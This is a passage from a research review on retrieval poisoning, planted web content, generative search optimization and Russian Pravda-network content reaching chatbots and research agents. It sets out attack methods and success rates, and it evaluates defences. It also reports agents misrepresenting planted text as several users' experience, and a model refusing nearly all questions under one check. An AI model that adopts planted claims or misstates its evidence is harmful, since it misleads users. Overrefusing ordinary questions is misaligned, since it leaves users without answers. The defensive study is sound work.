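The rate also depends on which chatbots are tested. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, accounting for 14 of the study's 21 such answers. Without Gemini, the rate would be about 2%. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, so a few that did badly could have raised its average. The 416 answers are also less informative than 416 independent tests would be, because they come from only 13 prompts and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same result each time. The 5% fairly describes those prompts on those four chatbots, but neither it nor NewsGuard's figure is a good estimate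 of how often ordinary users encounter Russian disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are topics with a lack of good sources. Of the 34 answers with such a link, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the researchers' own prompts on obscure topics, and none from prompts about widely debunked claims. They reason that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of prompts, while data voids would produce them only on obscure topics.

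This is good evidence that Pravda articles do not dominate chatbots' answers in general. It does not show whether the Pravda material that does appear came from training or retrieval, because training should also have its largest effect where few other pages exist. The links are better evidence of retrieval, since a chatbot that links to an article has probably just retrieved it. Most of the answers with links did not endorse the article's claim, and only four used a Pravda link to support a claim.

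That leaves 17 answers that supported a false claim without using a Pravda link as evidence. The chatbot might have learned the claim in training, found it on another site, or agreed with the prompt. Data voids explain why chatbots cite Pravda, but not fully why they sometimes repeat the false claims.

Data voids don't rule out manipulation either. A network that publishes millions of articles on obscure subjects will fill many voids, perhaps deliberately. Lawfare distinguishes laundered claims that end up in search results from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems, but the difference is one of intent, and either kind of text can reach an answer through training or search.

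Later evidence is limited. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) informally retried some of NewsGuard's prompts. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the false claims, that Azov fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump and that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, and linked to fact-checks. Developers may have fixed these answers after the publicity, so the retest provides little evidence about how the chatbots would handle new false claims.

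The network could still have reached some models' training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda pages, and many developers train on Wikipedia. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* reports NewsGuard's argument that blocking the network's sites would leave the same falsehoods in place elsewhere, because Pravda copies them from other outlets. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an open multilingual model, cites the network as a reason for filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training data. None of these sources shows that Pravda articles have changed a model's answers through training.

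The network's share of the English data is probably very small. If all 3.6 million of its articles were in English, passed the filters and had 500 tokens each, they would make up about 0.012% of English FineWeb. They would far outnumber the 250 documents that planted a trigger, but most of the network's claims also appear in pages that debunk them. By comparison, Li, Haider and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russia's official state media already in the dataset.

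### Asking again with search switched off

A researcher can separate the effects of training and retrieval by asking the same question with search on and off. With search off, no page can reach the context, so any tendency to repeat the claim must come from the weights or the question itself. If the claim appears only with search on, retrieval is the cause. The two Pravda audits did not publish rates for this comparison.

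A test must also compare models whose training data ends before the claim was published with models whose data ends after. The earlier models cannot have learned the claim, so their answers show how often a model agrees with such a prompt anyway. This baseline can be high, as it was for the recent events in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues.

Newer models also differ in other ways, and some may simply be more agreeable. To correct for this, the researcher can add control claims, which are similar falsehoods that nobody has published. With search off throughout, the effect of training is

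effect = (planted claims after − planted claims before) − (control claims after − control claims before)

where "after" and "before" are the rates at which the newer and older models repeat each set. In an invented example, the older model repeats 4% of both sets, while the newer model repeats 9% of the planted claims and 6% of the controls. The effect of training is then (9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 percentage points.

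Detecting an effect this small would take a larger study than either audit. A researcher would need about 1,900 independent answers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. Asking 13 questions many times would not be enough, because repeated answers to one question are not independent.

The test has practical problems too. A chatbot's settings may not turn off every source of outside text, such as saved memories, so using the model through a programming interface with no tools attached is safer. Developers can be vague about cutoff dates, and they sometimes update a model without changing its name.

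A positive result would show that the model learned the claim in training, but not which source it came from. The Pravda network republishes other outlets' stories, so the model could have learned the same claim from Russian state media or from a newspaper that debunked it. Attributing the effect to the network would require the model to reproduce a detail that appears only in the network's versions, such as a mistranslated name or a wrong date.

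## How well does planted web content work on real systems?

An answer is easiest to trace to a single web page when the page contains a detail that appears nowhere else. In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first, above some real reporters who had given permission and others he had invented. As evidence, he cited a South Dakota contest that never happened.

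In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated his text almost word for word, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. The systems almost certainly retrieved the page, because a day is far too short for a developer to train and release a new model. Gizmodo, however, blames companies for feeding unvetted web pages into their models.

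The article was in a data void, like the obscure topics on which chatbots cited the Pravda network. Hardly anyone had searched for the subject before, so a system that searched was very likely to find Germain's page and little else. P(E), the chance of exposure, was therefore close to 1. The systems then adopted an assertion from the website of the man it praised, with no hidden instructions and no evidence that a reader could check.

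One anecdote cannot give a success rate, and a reporter whose test had failed might not have written about it. The anecdote also doesn't show why Claude did not repeat the claim. Claude may have retrieved the page and rejected its claim, or never retrieved the page.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that named her the winner of a later contest, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks several blog posts and his BBC story had strengthened his claim, even though the story said the claim was false. A new article now had to compete with those pages both to be retrieved and to be believed.

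When Gizmodo checked, Google's AI Overview no longer named any champion. ChatGPT, after some prompting, linked to Germain's article but described the story as coming from a single misleading or humorous source. ChatGPT still retrieved the page, but it no longer repeated the claim as fact. The search probably also returned articles about the hoax, though OpenAI may have adjusted the system too. Germain had written a second hoax, about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the interview, after the BBC story had come out, the AI Overview described two officers Germain had invented.

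### Adding text to a page that systems already use

In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), which preceded Germain's test, Zou, Geng and colleagues put a few malicious texts into a RAG system's document store and got the system to give their chosen answers to specific questions, as Zhang and colleagues describe it. Such an attack works only if the retriever selects the planted text, which has probability P(E), and the model then gives the planter's answer, which has probability P(M|E).

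Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech point out that such experiments generally assume the attacker can write to the document store, which is often unrealistic for a company's private files. Anyone can publish on the web, but getting a new page retrieved is hard enough to support a search optimization industry worth more than $80 billion a year. The researchers studied how an attacker could avoid both obstacles by adding text to a public page that search engines already return.

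The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports. The researchers looked for topics where people often ask online communities for advice and where manipulation could do harm, such as antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and cancelling a Comcast internet contract, so their figures do not describe searches in general.

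User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. Although an agent's searches vary from run to run, the agents often retrieved the same pages again. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one user-generated page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

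For commercial agents, the researchers could observe only citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research (3 of 748). OpenAI's agent may retrieve such pages without citing them, but these figures give less reason to think a planted comment would affect its reports.

### What the planted text achieved

The researchers used software to alter search results instead of posting anything on the live web. Whenever Google returned a target page, the software changed that page's text before it reached the agent. In the main test, it added about 13 words promoting an invented product, service or restaurant to the page's search snippet, which was normally about 25 words long. In another test, it added about 130 words to the end of up to three full Reddit threads per topic. The table gives the results as percentages.

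| Test | Agent | Exposed to the text | Named the invented entity, if exposed | Named it, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet of one page | Co-STORM | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| Snippet of one page | STORM | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| Snippet of one page | OmniThink | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |
| Up to three full threads | Co-STORM | 35.7 | 52.5 | 18.8 |
| Up to three full threads | STORM | 75.6 | 40.6 | 30.7 |
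| Up to three full threads | OmniThink | 61.7 | 29.7 | 18.3 |

The last column is the product of the two before it.

Two of these results are easy to misquote because Zhang and colleagues misdescribe them in places. In their results, 38–51% is the share of exposed reports that mention the invented entity. They describe it correctly in their introduction, but in their abstract they call it the share of all reports that cite the planted text. Among all reports, 22–37% mention the entity. The longer text made up at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved in a run, not 4% of a thread, as they write. Adding 130 words to a typical thread of 1,000 words would make the planted text more than a tenth of the thread.

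The names were invented, so P(M|not E) was zero and the planted text caused every mention. The text was plain. One example told readers to choose a restaurant called Sol Azteca for authentic Mexican food near Austin, and Co-STORM's report called the restaurant "highly recommended." On the one topic where the researchers varied the text's length, a single sentence produced at least as many mentions as a passage of about 130 words.

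An unsupported assertion was therefore often enough. The researchers did not compare different phrasings of the same claim, so wording may still have an effect. They had also used a language model to write the original passages in a style meant to appeal to AI search, then shortened them.

A mention is also weak evidence of persuasion, because an agent can add Sol Azteca to a list of restaurants without rejecting anything it learned in training or found elsewhere. Some mentions were lukewarm, such as a statement that some Comcast customers had turned to an invented cancellation service. The agents named an invented cryptocurrency less often. When exposed to the planted content, STORM never named it, and the other two agents named it in 22% and 30% of reports. For brunch restaurants, the three rates ranged from 30% to 89%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are more sceptical of an unknown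 cryptocurrency, but most topics had only 11 questions, so the rates for individual topics are imprecise.

Citation counts would have overstated the planted text's success, because Co-STORM cited the altered page in every exposed report but named the invented entity in only about half of them.

Planting text on more pages did not always increase mentions. When the software altered every page from a subreddit or similar forum instead of one page, STORM's exposure rose from 76% to 90%, and its overall mention rate rose from 37% to 51%. OmniThink's exposure rose from 57% to 86%, but mentions among exposed reports fell from 38% to 23%, so its overall mention rate fell slightly, to 20%.

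Part of OmniThink's resistance probably comes from retrieval. Zhang and colleagues count a run as exposed once the altered text reaches the agent. OmniThink then selects only the three passages closest in meaning to each section of its report, so the model that writes the section may never have the planted text in context. In those runs, the low mention rate doesn't measure whether the text would have persuaded the model.

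### From the test to the live web

As on the real web, the planted text in the test had no effect unless Google returned the page. But the test leaves out moderators, who might delete a comment, and the delay before a search engine indexes a new comment. In the snippet test, the added words also always appeared in the snippet. A real search engine chooses which few words of a page to show, and could easily leave out a new comment.

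The researchers also chose their target pages from the agents' own searches, which outsiders usually cannot see. But they put the text at the end of each thread, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

In Jeripity Venkata's results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted nearly every false sentence that appeared alone, so there is little reason to rely on a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini to be more careful.

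After Zhang and colleagues released a draft, they learned that moderators of Reddit communities about supplements were already dealing with such spam. They then adapted 460 questions from these communities and ran them through Co-STORM. This time, the planted text was an invented user's comment about switching to a supplement that does not exist. The agent encountered the text for 99 questions and named the supplement in 46 of the 460 reports (10%).

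Exposure accounts for most of the difference between this 10% and Co-STORM's 31% in the main test. Exposure fell from 60.6% to 21.5%, while the mention rate given exposure fell only from 50.6% to 46.5%. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the greater variety of questions.

The paper describes the 10% as a rate of recommendation, but it is a count of mentions. In the paper's example, the agent reported that some users of a real drug had switched to alternatives such as the invented one "for better results in energy and recovery." This is not quite a recommendation, but the agent turned one person's invented comment into the experience of several people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it was.

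### Testing defences

Zhang and colleagues tried blocking sources, filtering the retrieved text and checking the finished report. To block sources, they stopped Co-STORM from using eight user-generated sites. This keeps out comments planted on those sites, but not comments on forums missing from the list. Co-STORM did not search for replacements, so it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5.

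The researchers conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, but a grading model's average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that such scores may miss the value of first-hand accounts. That is plausible, but it means nobody has measured how much blocking really harms the reports.

Next, they tested whether software could detect planted text by how unusual it was. A common filter discards highly unpredictable passages, which can catch machine-tuned strings. But the planted sentences were more predictable than ordinary comments, probably because a language model had written them. Given a random planted snippet and a random genuine one, the best of the three detectors would rate the planted one as more predictable about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter against unpredictable text would therefore tend to discard genuine comments and keep planted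 ones.

Another defence is to have a language model judge each snippet. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if it checked only user-generated pages and 33% to 61% if it checked every page, but they did not test how well it works. They conclude that none of the defences they evaluated stopped the attack without making the reports worse, but that conclusion does not cover snippet checking.

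Finally, they checked whether a manipulated report looked different from a clean one. Manipulated reports resembled clean reports on the same question more than clean reports on different questions in the topic resembled each other. This is a weak test, because two answers to the same question will usually be similar. A better baseline would be the similarity between two clean reports on the same question. Still, they are probably right that such checks fail, since a planted recommendation often changes only a sentence or two.

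### How common is planting?

Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, trained a classifier to detect GEO edits, using pairs of pages from before and after an edit. They wanted to estimate how much of the web people have already optimized for AI search. Training pushed the classifier to score a page higher after a GEO edit, but about the same after a language model had only corrected its grammar and phrasing.

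They ran the classifier on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries, using links collected by Grossman and colleagues. It flagged 8.9% of the pages. The share was slightly higher for Gemini (9.1%) than for ordinary Google results (8.1%). Among pages with a last-modified date, the share was 7.0% for 2024, 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

Part of this apparently rapid growth may be false alarms. The classifier's test scores imply that it wrongly flags about 12% of AI-written pages that have no GEO edits, compared with about 1% of pages that people originally wrote. The flagged share would rise if AI wrote a larger share of pages, even without more GEO editing. For example, if AI-written pages went from 20% to 60% of the total, false alarms would add about four percentage points, a little under half of the rise from 2024 to 2026.

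The dates are also a poor guide to change over time. Pages last modified in 2026 come from sites that are still maintained, and such sites may be more likely to optimize their pages in any year than sites with pages untouched since 2024. In addition, only about a fifth of the pages had a usable date.

A flagged page may also be entirely truthful. Among the most frequently retrieved sites, Amazon had the highest rate, with 11 of 54 pages flagged. Sellers there have a clear reason to improve their listings. The classifier flagged none of the 613 English Wikipedia pages. Chu and colleagues rated 69% of the citations on flagged pages as hard to verify, mostly because the links led to sites with little editorial control. But they did not rate the citations on other pages, so they cannot say whether flagged pages cite worse sources.

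The 8.9% is thus a rough estimate of optimization, which includes an unknown share of planted falsehoods. The estimate could also miss planted comments, because a sentence at the bottom of a long thread barely changes the page. Chu and colleagues found that several existing detectors often missed edits to a small part of a page.

Most of the evidence about deliberate planting comes from journalists and moderators. Gizmodo lists several of Germain's examples. One cannabis gummy brand got the false claim that its products have no side effects into AI answers. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold-backed retirement accounts came directly from press releases promoting the companies that ranked highly in those answers.

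Germain also mentions an unnamed study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a list by a company that ranked itself first in about 44% of cases. He doesn't say how the study got this number, so it is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite marketers who claim that optimizing for AI has increased their clients' profits, but marketers have an interest in making that claim.

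### How communities and Google responded

In 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, many of which are grey-market compounds. They complained that sellers were covertly spamming the community to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that they also limited discussion of both subjects to weekly threads. Wikipedia editors have noticed a similar flood of brand promotion, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

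Moderators can see suspicious posts but have to infer why someone wrote them. The r/biohackers moderators also complained about a surge of interest in peptides and heavy use of AI in posts, so some of what they removed may have come from enthusiasts. Their rule makes it harder to create a new page that matches a likely question about a peptide. But anyone who can comment in a weekly thread can still plant a sentence there, and honest users have lost their separate discussions.

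Google changed the wording of its spam policy on 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Search Engine Land reports that the policy previously defined spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly, and that it now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search." Google made the change to clarify that the policy covers all of Google Search, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules.

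Google also issued more specific warnings that spring. Search Engine Roundtable's *April May 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) mentions one against self-serving "best of" lists, the format Germain used. Its *June 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) lists another against manipulating mentions for AI.

Google's penalties work through retrieval. Google may rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results, which reduces P(E) but does not make the model more careful with the pages that remain. This works well in a case like Germain's, where Google could drop a single page without losing anything useful. It works less well for planted comments. Google's policy covers spam in forum threads and acknowledges that site owners are often unaware of it, but demoting a thread would also push down the honest comments in it. The policy applies only to Google Search, so a page that Google demotes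 could still reach a chatbot that uses another search provider.

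## How does the route of influence change the risk and the defences?

A search engine can drop a page within hours, but that doesn't change a model that has already trained on the page. The table compares the routes from the point of view of someone who wants to spread a false claim. "E" marks entries based mainly on experiments or documented cases, and "R" marks entries based on reasoning about how the systems work. The first two columns describe two stages of one attack, because a retrieved page does no harm until the model adopts its claim.

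| | Being retrieved | Being believed | Being obeyed | Being learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A page that ranks, or a comment on one (E) | Control of some of the page's text (E) | A retrieved page, or a link that users click (E) | Pages that crawlers collect and filters keep (E) |
| Cost | One article in a data void (E); high where competition is strong (R) | One plain sentence can be enough (E) | Low, with free tools for making links (E) | Low for obscure topics, high for well-covered ones (R) |
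| People reached | Those whose questions lead to the page (R) | Some of those; 38–51% of exposed reports in one test (E) | Those whose assistant processes the page or link (R) | Potentially everyone who asks the model about the topic (R) |
| Delay | Under a day in one case (E) | None after retrieval (R) | None, or longer if the assistant saves the command (R) | Usually months (R) |
| Persistence after removal | Until the search index updates (R) | Until the context is cleared (R) | The same, unless the assistant saved it (R) | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model (R) |
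| Visibility to the user | Often a citation, but not always (E) | The claim is visible, but not why the model adopted it (E) | Often hidden (E) | No citation (R) |
| Who can repair it | Search engine, site owner or moderators (E) | Developer (E) | Developer; users can delete saved memories (R) | Developer (R) |

The training column rests mostly on reasoning, because the experimenters put their documents straight into the training data.

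A weak effect can do more harm than a strong one if it lasts longer. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask a model about a product. The model retrieves a planted comment for 20% of them and adopts its claim half the time, and moderators delete the comment after ten days. The claim then appears in 1,000 answers. If training instead makes the model only three percentage points more likely to repeat the claim, but the model stays in use for 200 days, the claim appears in 6,000 extra answers. However, the planter has much less control over training. If the attempt has a 10% chance of working, the expected number of extra answers falls to 600.

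Companies also decide how many people a page can reach. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews answered 1% of their Covid queries in 2024 and 66% of the same queries in 2025. AI answers about Covid showed references 50% of the time, compared with 92% for other topics, which left many of these users with no cited page to inspect.

### Filtering what reaches the model

Blocking or demoting a whole page, as Google does under its spam policy, also removes the honest comments on it. Filters that examine each passage can be more selective. Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested several of these filters in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, using 247 questions with five web sources each. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one source in two ways. One version improved the presentation and kept the facts, while the other added a false claim in at least three places, with support such as invented experts or studies.

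Three open models then answered from the retrieved passages, and a judging model scored each answer. An answer that stated the false claim plainly scored 100%, one that hedged it or also gave the truth scored 50%, and a correct answer scored 0%. The table gives the average scores.

| Filter | What it removes | False-claim score | Passages removed when no source was altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7 | – |
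| Granite Guardian | Harmful text | 54.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text in unsafe categories | 52.5 | 0.7 |
| C-GEO Guard | Text that resembles manipulated rewrites | 29.2 | 2.3 |

The two general safety filters did little because a calm false statement contains nothing overtly abusive or dangerous. C-GEO Guard, which Zheng and colleagues built for this purpose, turns each passage into a vector and compares it with the average vector for each of eight kinds of manipulation, such as fake citations. It removes the passage if it matches any of them closely enough. Answers to questions with unaltered sources stayed about as accurate as before.

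C-GEO Guard detects a style of manipulation and does not check facts, so a plainly written lie might get past it. In another test on one model, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the false pages from new instructions that did not require repetition. The guard then reduced the score by 32%, from 50.6% to 34.4%, compared with a 47% reduction on the original pages. The researchers did not test attackers who write to avoid the detector.

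They also argue that a filter can strengthen an attack by removing honest passages that contradict it. With Granite Guardian as the filter, Llama 4's results got worse on 74 questions and better on 57. But the filter removed only 17 of some 2,780 passages (about 0.6%), so it cannot have caused most of those 131 changes. Random variation in the answers or the scoring more likely explains them.

Another of their tests shows the limits of checking an answer against its sources. After writing a draft, the model had to judge whether the retrieved passages supported it, and refuse to answer if they did not. A planted passage supports the planted claim, so the false answer can pass. On Qwen 3.5, this check blocked 8 answers when one source was false and 12 when all were unaltered. Llama 4 refused to answer 98.4% of questions when the sources were unaltered.

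### Demoting pages for being optimized

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, tried to counter rewrites that keep a page's facts but make AI systems more likely to cite it. Their defence, GEO Defender, combines a retrained reranker with written guidance for the answering model on judging sources. They tested it on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three open models. Each question came with ten pages, one of them rewritten by one of seven published GEO methods, and the reranker passed five pages to the model. GEO Defender cut the average share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source from 50.32% to 6.20%.

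The reranker learned from pairs of pages, with only 36 examples to draw on. In each pair, the original page or another relevant page should outrank the rewritten one. The training compares how far the new reranker has moved each page from its place under the old one:

r = ln(new ranking probability / old ranking probability)

Suppose the old reranker gave the original page a probability of 0.10 and the rewrite 0.20, and the new one gives them 0.12 and 0.05. Then r is 0.18 for the original and −1.39 for the rewrite. Training widens the gap between these two values, and a separate penalty discourages the reranker from moving honest pages by different amounts.

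On GPT-5.5, the two parts were about equally effective on their own. The reranker alone reduced use of the rewritten page from 45.45% to 10.06%, the written guidance alone to 10.39%, and both together to 5.03%. However, the guidance alone made the model use the other pages less, while the reranker alone made it use them more.

These results are impressive, but it is debatable whether the target is an attack. The rewritten page is no less true than the original. Five of the ten pages reach the model, so a page chosen at random would reach it half the time without any rewriting. A page that answers use only 6% of the time is probably doing much worse than an ordinary page. A reranker could also demote an honest page that a plumber rewrote for clarity, because it cannot observe the author's intent. Martinez raises a related concern that strict filters may penalize small publishers who legitimately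 describe their products, while permissive ones favour whoever can publish the most.

C-GEO Guard avoids much of this problem because Zheng and colleagues trained it to leave truthful rewrites alone. It removed only 2.2% of passages when the rewritten source was truthful. But its results are not directly comparable with GEO Defender's. Wen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* that benchmarks often allow different kinds of edit. The two evaluations also define success differently, as one counts false claims in the answer and the other counts use of a page.

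A wider range of sources would make answers depend less on any single page. Aral and colleagues propose that platforms set diversity quotas for reliable sources. Martinez describes GRADA, a reranking method that uses the relationships between documents. It reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80%, with a limited loss of accuracy.

### Answering from each passage separately

Even if a planted passage reaches the model, the system can limit its influence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called RobustRAG. It has the model answer from each passage separately, rather than from all of them in one context, and then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions.

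For example, if someone asks whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1913, and one of the five passages the search returns was planted to say 1913, that passage can add only one vote for 1913.

| Answers from the four genuine passages | Lead for 1931 | Final vote, 1931 to 1913 | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four say 1931 | 4 | 4–1 | Yes |
| Three say 1931, one says 1913 | 2 | 3–2 | Yes |
| Two say 1931, one says 1913, one has no answer | 1 | 2–2 | No |
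| Two say 1931, two say 1913 | 0 | 2–3 | No |

The result is safe if the leading answer leads by more votes than there are planted passages. This holds whatever a planted passage contains, including a command to the model or a machine-tuned string, because the model never has that passage in context when it answers from the others.

Voting is harder with free-text answers because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from them. Another adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when given each context separately.

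Xiang and colleagues tested the method mainly on two small models from 2023, with ten passages, one of them malicious. With no attack, Llama 2 7B answered 78% of multiple-choice questions correctly with voting and 79% without it. For 69% of the questions, the method guaranteed a right answer under any attack on one passage. On short free-text answers, the guaranteed share was only 26% to 38% for the two models. But the attacks the researchers tried did less damage than these guarantees allow for. Injected commands succeeded on 66% to 97% of short-answer questions without the method and on 5% to 15% with it.

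RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also reduced the quality of longer answers, and it cannot easily answer questions that require combining facts from several passages. It provided no guarantee when half of the passages were malicious.

A more fundamental problem is that a vote counts each page separately, even when several pages repeat the same source. In the earlier hearing-aid example, five copies of a press release would outvote two independent tests, and the method would protect the answer that is probably wrong. A single correct page about a recent event would also lose to several outdated ones.

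*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated calls to the model. It forms every combination of a fixed number of passages, represents each combination as a vector, and chooses one near the centre of the majority. This guarantees a limit on how far planted text can shift the chosen vector, but only while most combinations contain no planted text. If one of five passages is planted, six of the ten possible pairs are clean. If two are planted, only three pairs are clean and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when the guarantee holds, the answer can be wrong. With 20% of the passages poisoned, the paper reports attack success rates as low as 1% and accuracy of 71%.

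### Weighing sources and finding copies

A system could give more weight to reliable sources. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples passages according to a reliability score and keeps a guarantee that holds with high probability. This approach depends on good scores. Schuster and colleagues distinguish presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, which comes from what third parties say about it. A score based on whether a page is from a newspaper or a forum uses only presumed credibility. A score for a whole site cannot separate a planted comment from an honest one in the same thread.

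The evidence that current scores help is thin. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested reliability scores set by hand on ten questions, and results on two of them were worse than without the scores. The adversarial documents also carried labels for unreliable kinds of source, which made them easier to demote than a disguised advertisement would be. In an experiment for *ConflictScore* (2026), an open OpenAI model first assessed how trustworthy its documents were, which raised its score on a truthfulness test only from 85.03 to 85.19. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) left sites of medium credibility out of its main tests because models had struggled to tell them apart from more and less credible ones.

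Checking whether sources are independent would address the problem of copies. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a judging model trace each source to its "evidence root" instead of counting outlets. Under this rule, two reporters who each interviewed witnesses count as two sources, while ten articles based on one press release count as one.

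Copies are hard to recognize, though. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a text-similarity detector missed every copy that a language model had rewritten. Checking whether an article added new names and quotations worked better, reducing the share of reworded lies that a judging model accepted from 67% to between 14% and 41%, depending on the test. But the check recognized only 17% of ordinary articles derived from a shared source, and an attacker can weaken it by inventing details.

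Missing a single copy can matter, because the judging model then counts two sources instead of one. If a detector catches each of ten copies with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it will miss at least one 65% of the time. Sites that coordinate without copying each other avoid this kind of detection. On real articles, removing copies made Llama 3.2 accept fewer lies, but it also lowered acceptance of true claims by ten percentage points, because repetition had helped persuade the model of those too.

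### Commands and training data

Developers can make a model less likely to obey commands in web pages by training it on documents that contain such commands. Each example pairs a user's request with a document containing a command to do something else, and the model is rewarded for completing the user's request. This doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore such commands, because it still receives everything as one stream of text. The training can also go too far and make the model ignore instructions that the user wants it to follow, such as the steps in a setup guide.

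Martinez also recommends limiting documents' authority. For instance, an assistant could require the user's approval before saving anything to memory. That would also help with the prefilled links that Microsoft found, which training the model to distrust documents would not stop. Neither measure protects against an invented review, because it contains no command.

Keeping planted text out of training data is hard because copies spread to other sites. In the Chinese data that Waight and colleagues examined, removing known government and news sites would have cut the share of official text only from 1.64% to about 1.44%. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would catch more copies, but not paraphrases.

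Developers can also record provenance, meaning where and when they obtained each document. If someone later exposes a network of fake sites, the developer can identify which models trained on its pages and exclude those pages from future training. These records do not keep planted text out in the first place, and the affected models would still need further training or replacement. Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest that telling such a model it has learned something false may not be enough.

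### When distrust does more harm than good

A model that ignores every page is safe from false ones but cannot accept true corrections. Li, Shao and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem when they added a fixed instruction to scrutinize possibly manipulated sources instead of using GEO Defender.

On GPT-5.5, the instruction reduced use of the rewritten page from 45.45% to 36.36%. It also reduced a measure of how much the model used the other pages, from 89.66% to 71.67% of the level without an attack. Both are relative reductions of 20%, so the model used pages less in general and got no better at choosing between them. But the rewritten page's influence on the answer, as scored by a judging model, fell by a third, so the instruction may have been slightly selective. On the other four models, the instruction had little effect on either kind of page.

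A simple calculation shows when general distrust is worthwhile. Consider only questions on which a page contradicts the model, and suppose that the page is right 90% of the time and the model is right otherwise. A model that always follows the page is then right 90% of the time, and one that never does is right 10% of the time. If distrust makes the model follow true and false pages only 80% of the time, its accuracy is

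0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

A selective defence that makes the model follow 98% of true pages and 50% of false ones raises accuracy to about 93%. Distrusting pages in general would be worthwhile only if following a false page did more than nine times as much harm as following a true page did good. That may be true when a page tells an agent to send someone money, but probably not when it gives a museum's opening hours.

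Tests of a defence should therefore include true pages as well as false ones. C-GEO Guard did well on both in tests by Zheng and colleagues. However, if the model answers a question correctly from its other sources, that question does not test whether the model can still accept a correction from a single page.

### Disclosure and audits

Technical defences against falsehood do not address advertising that is accurate but undisclosed. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, that such advertising needs regulation. They also worry that when many people rely on the same AI search system, a small change in which sources it retrieves can redirect all their attention at once.

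To address concentration, Wen, Zhang and colleagues propose that users should be able to find out why a system chose its sources and see an answer based on different ones. They also propose that regulators require companies to describe in general terms how they select and rank sources. One objection is that AI answers already have citations, so users can challenge them much as they challenge search results. The researchers reply that citations do not show which pages the system excluded. This is a good point, although ordinary search engines do not fully explain their exclusions either.

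On advertising, the researchers propose labelling an answer when a source that shaped it has a commercial interest. The system would look for clear signs, such as affiliate links or the code that websites use to mark sponsored links. Critics object that labels will sometimes be wrong and may reduce trust in accurate information. The researchers accept that false labels are a danger, so they want to use only clear signs and test how users respond.

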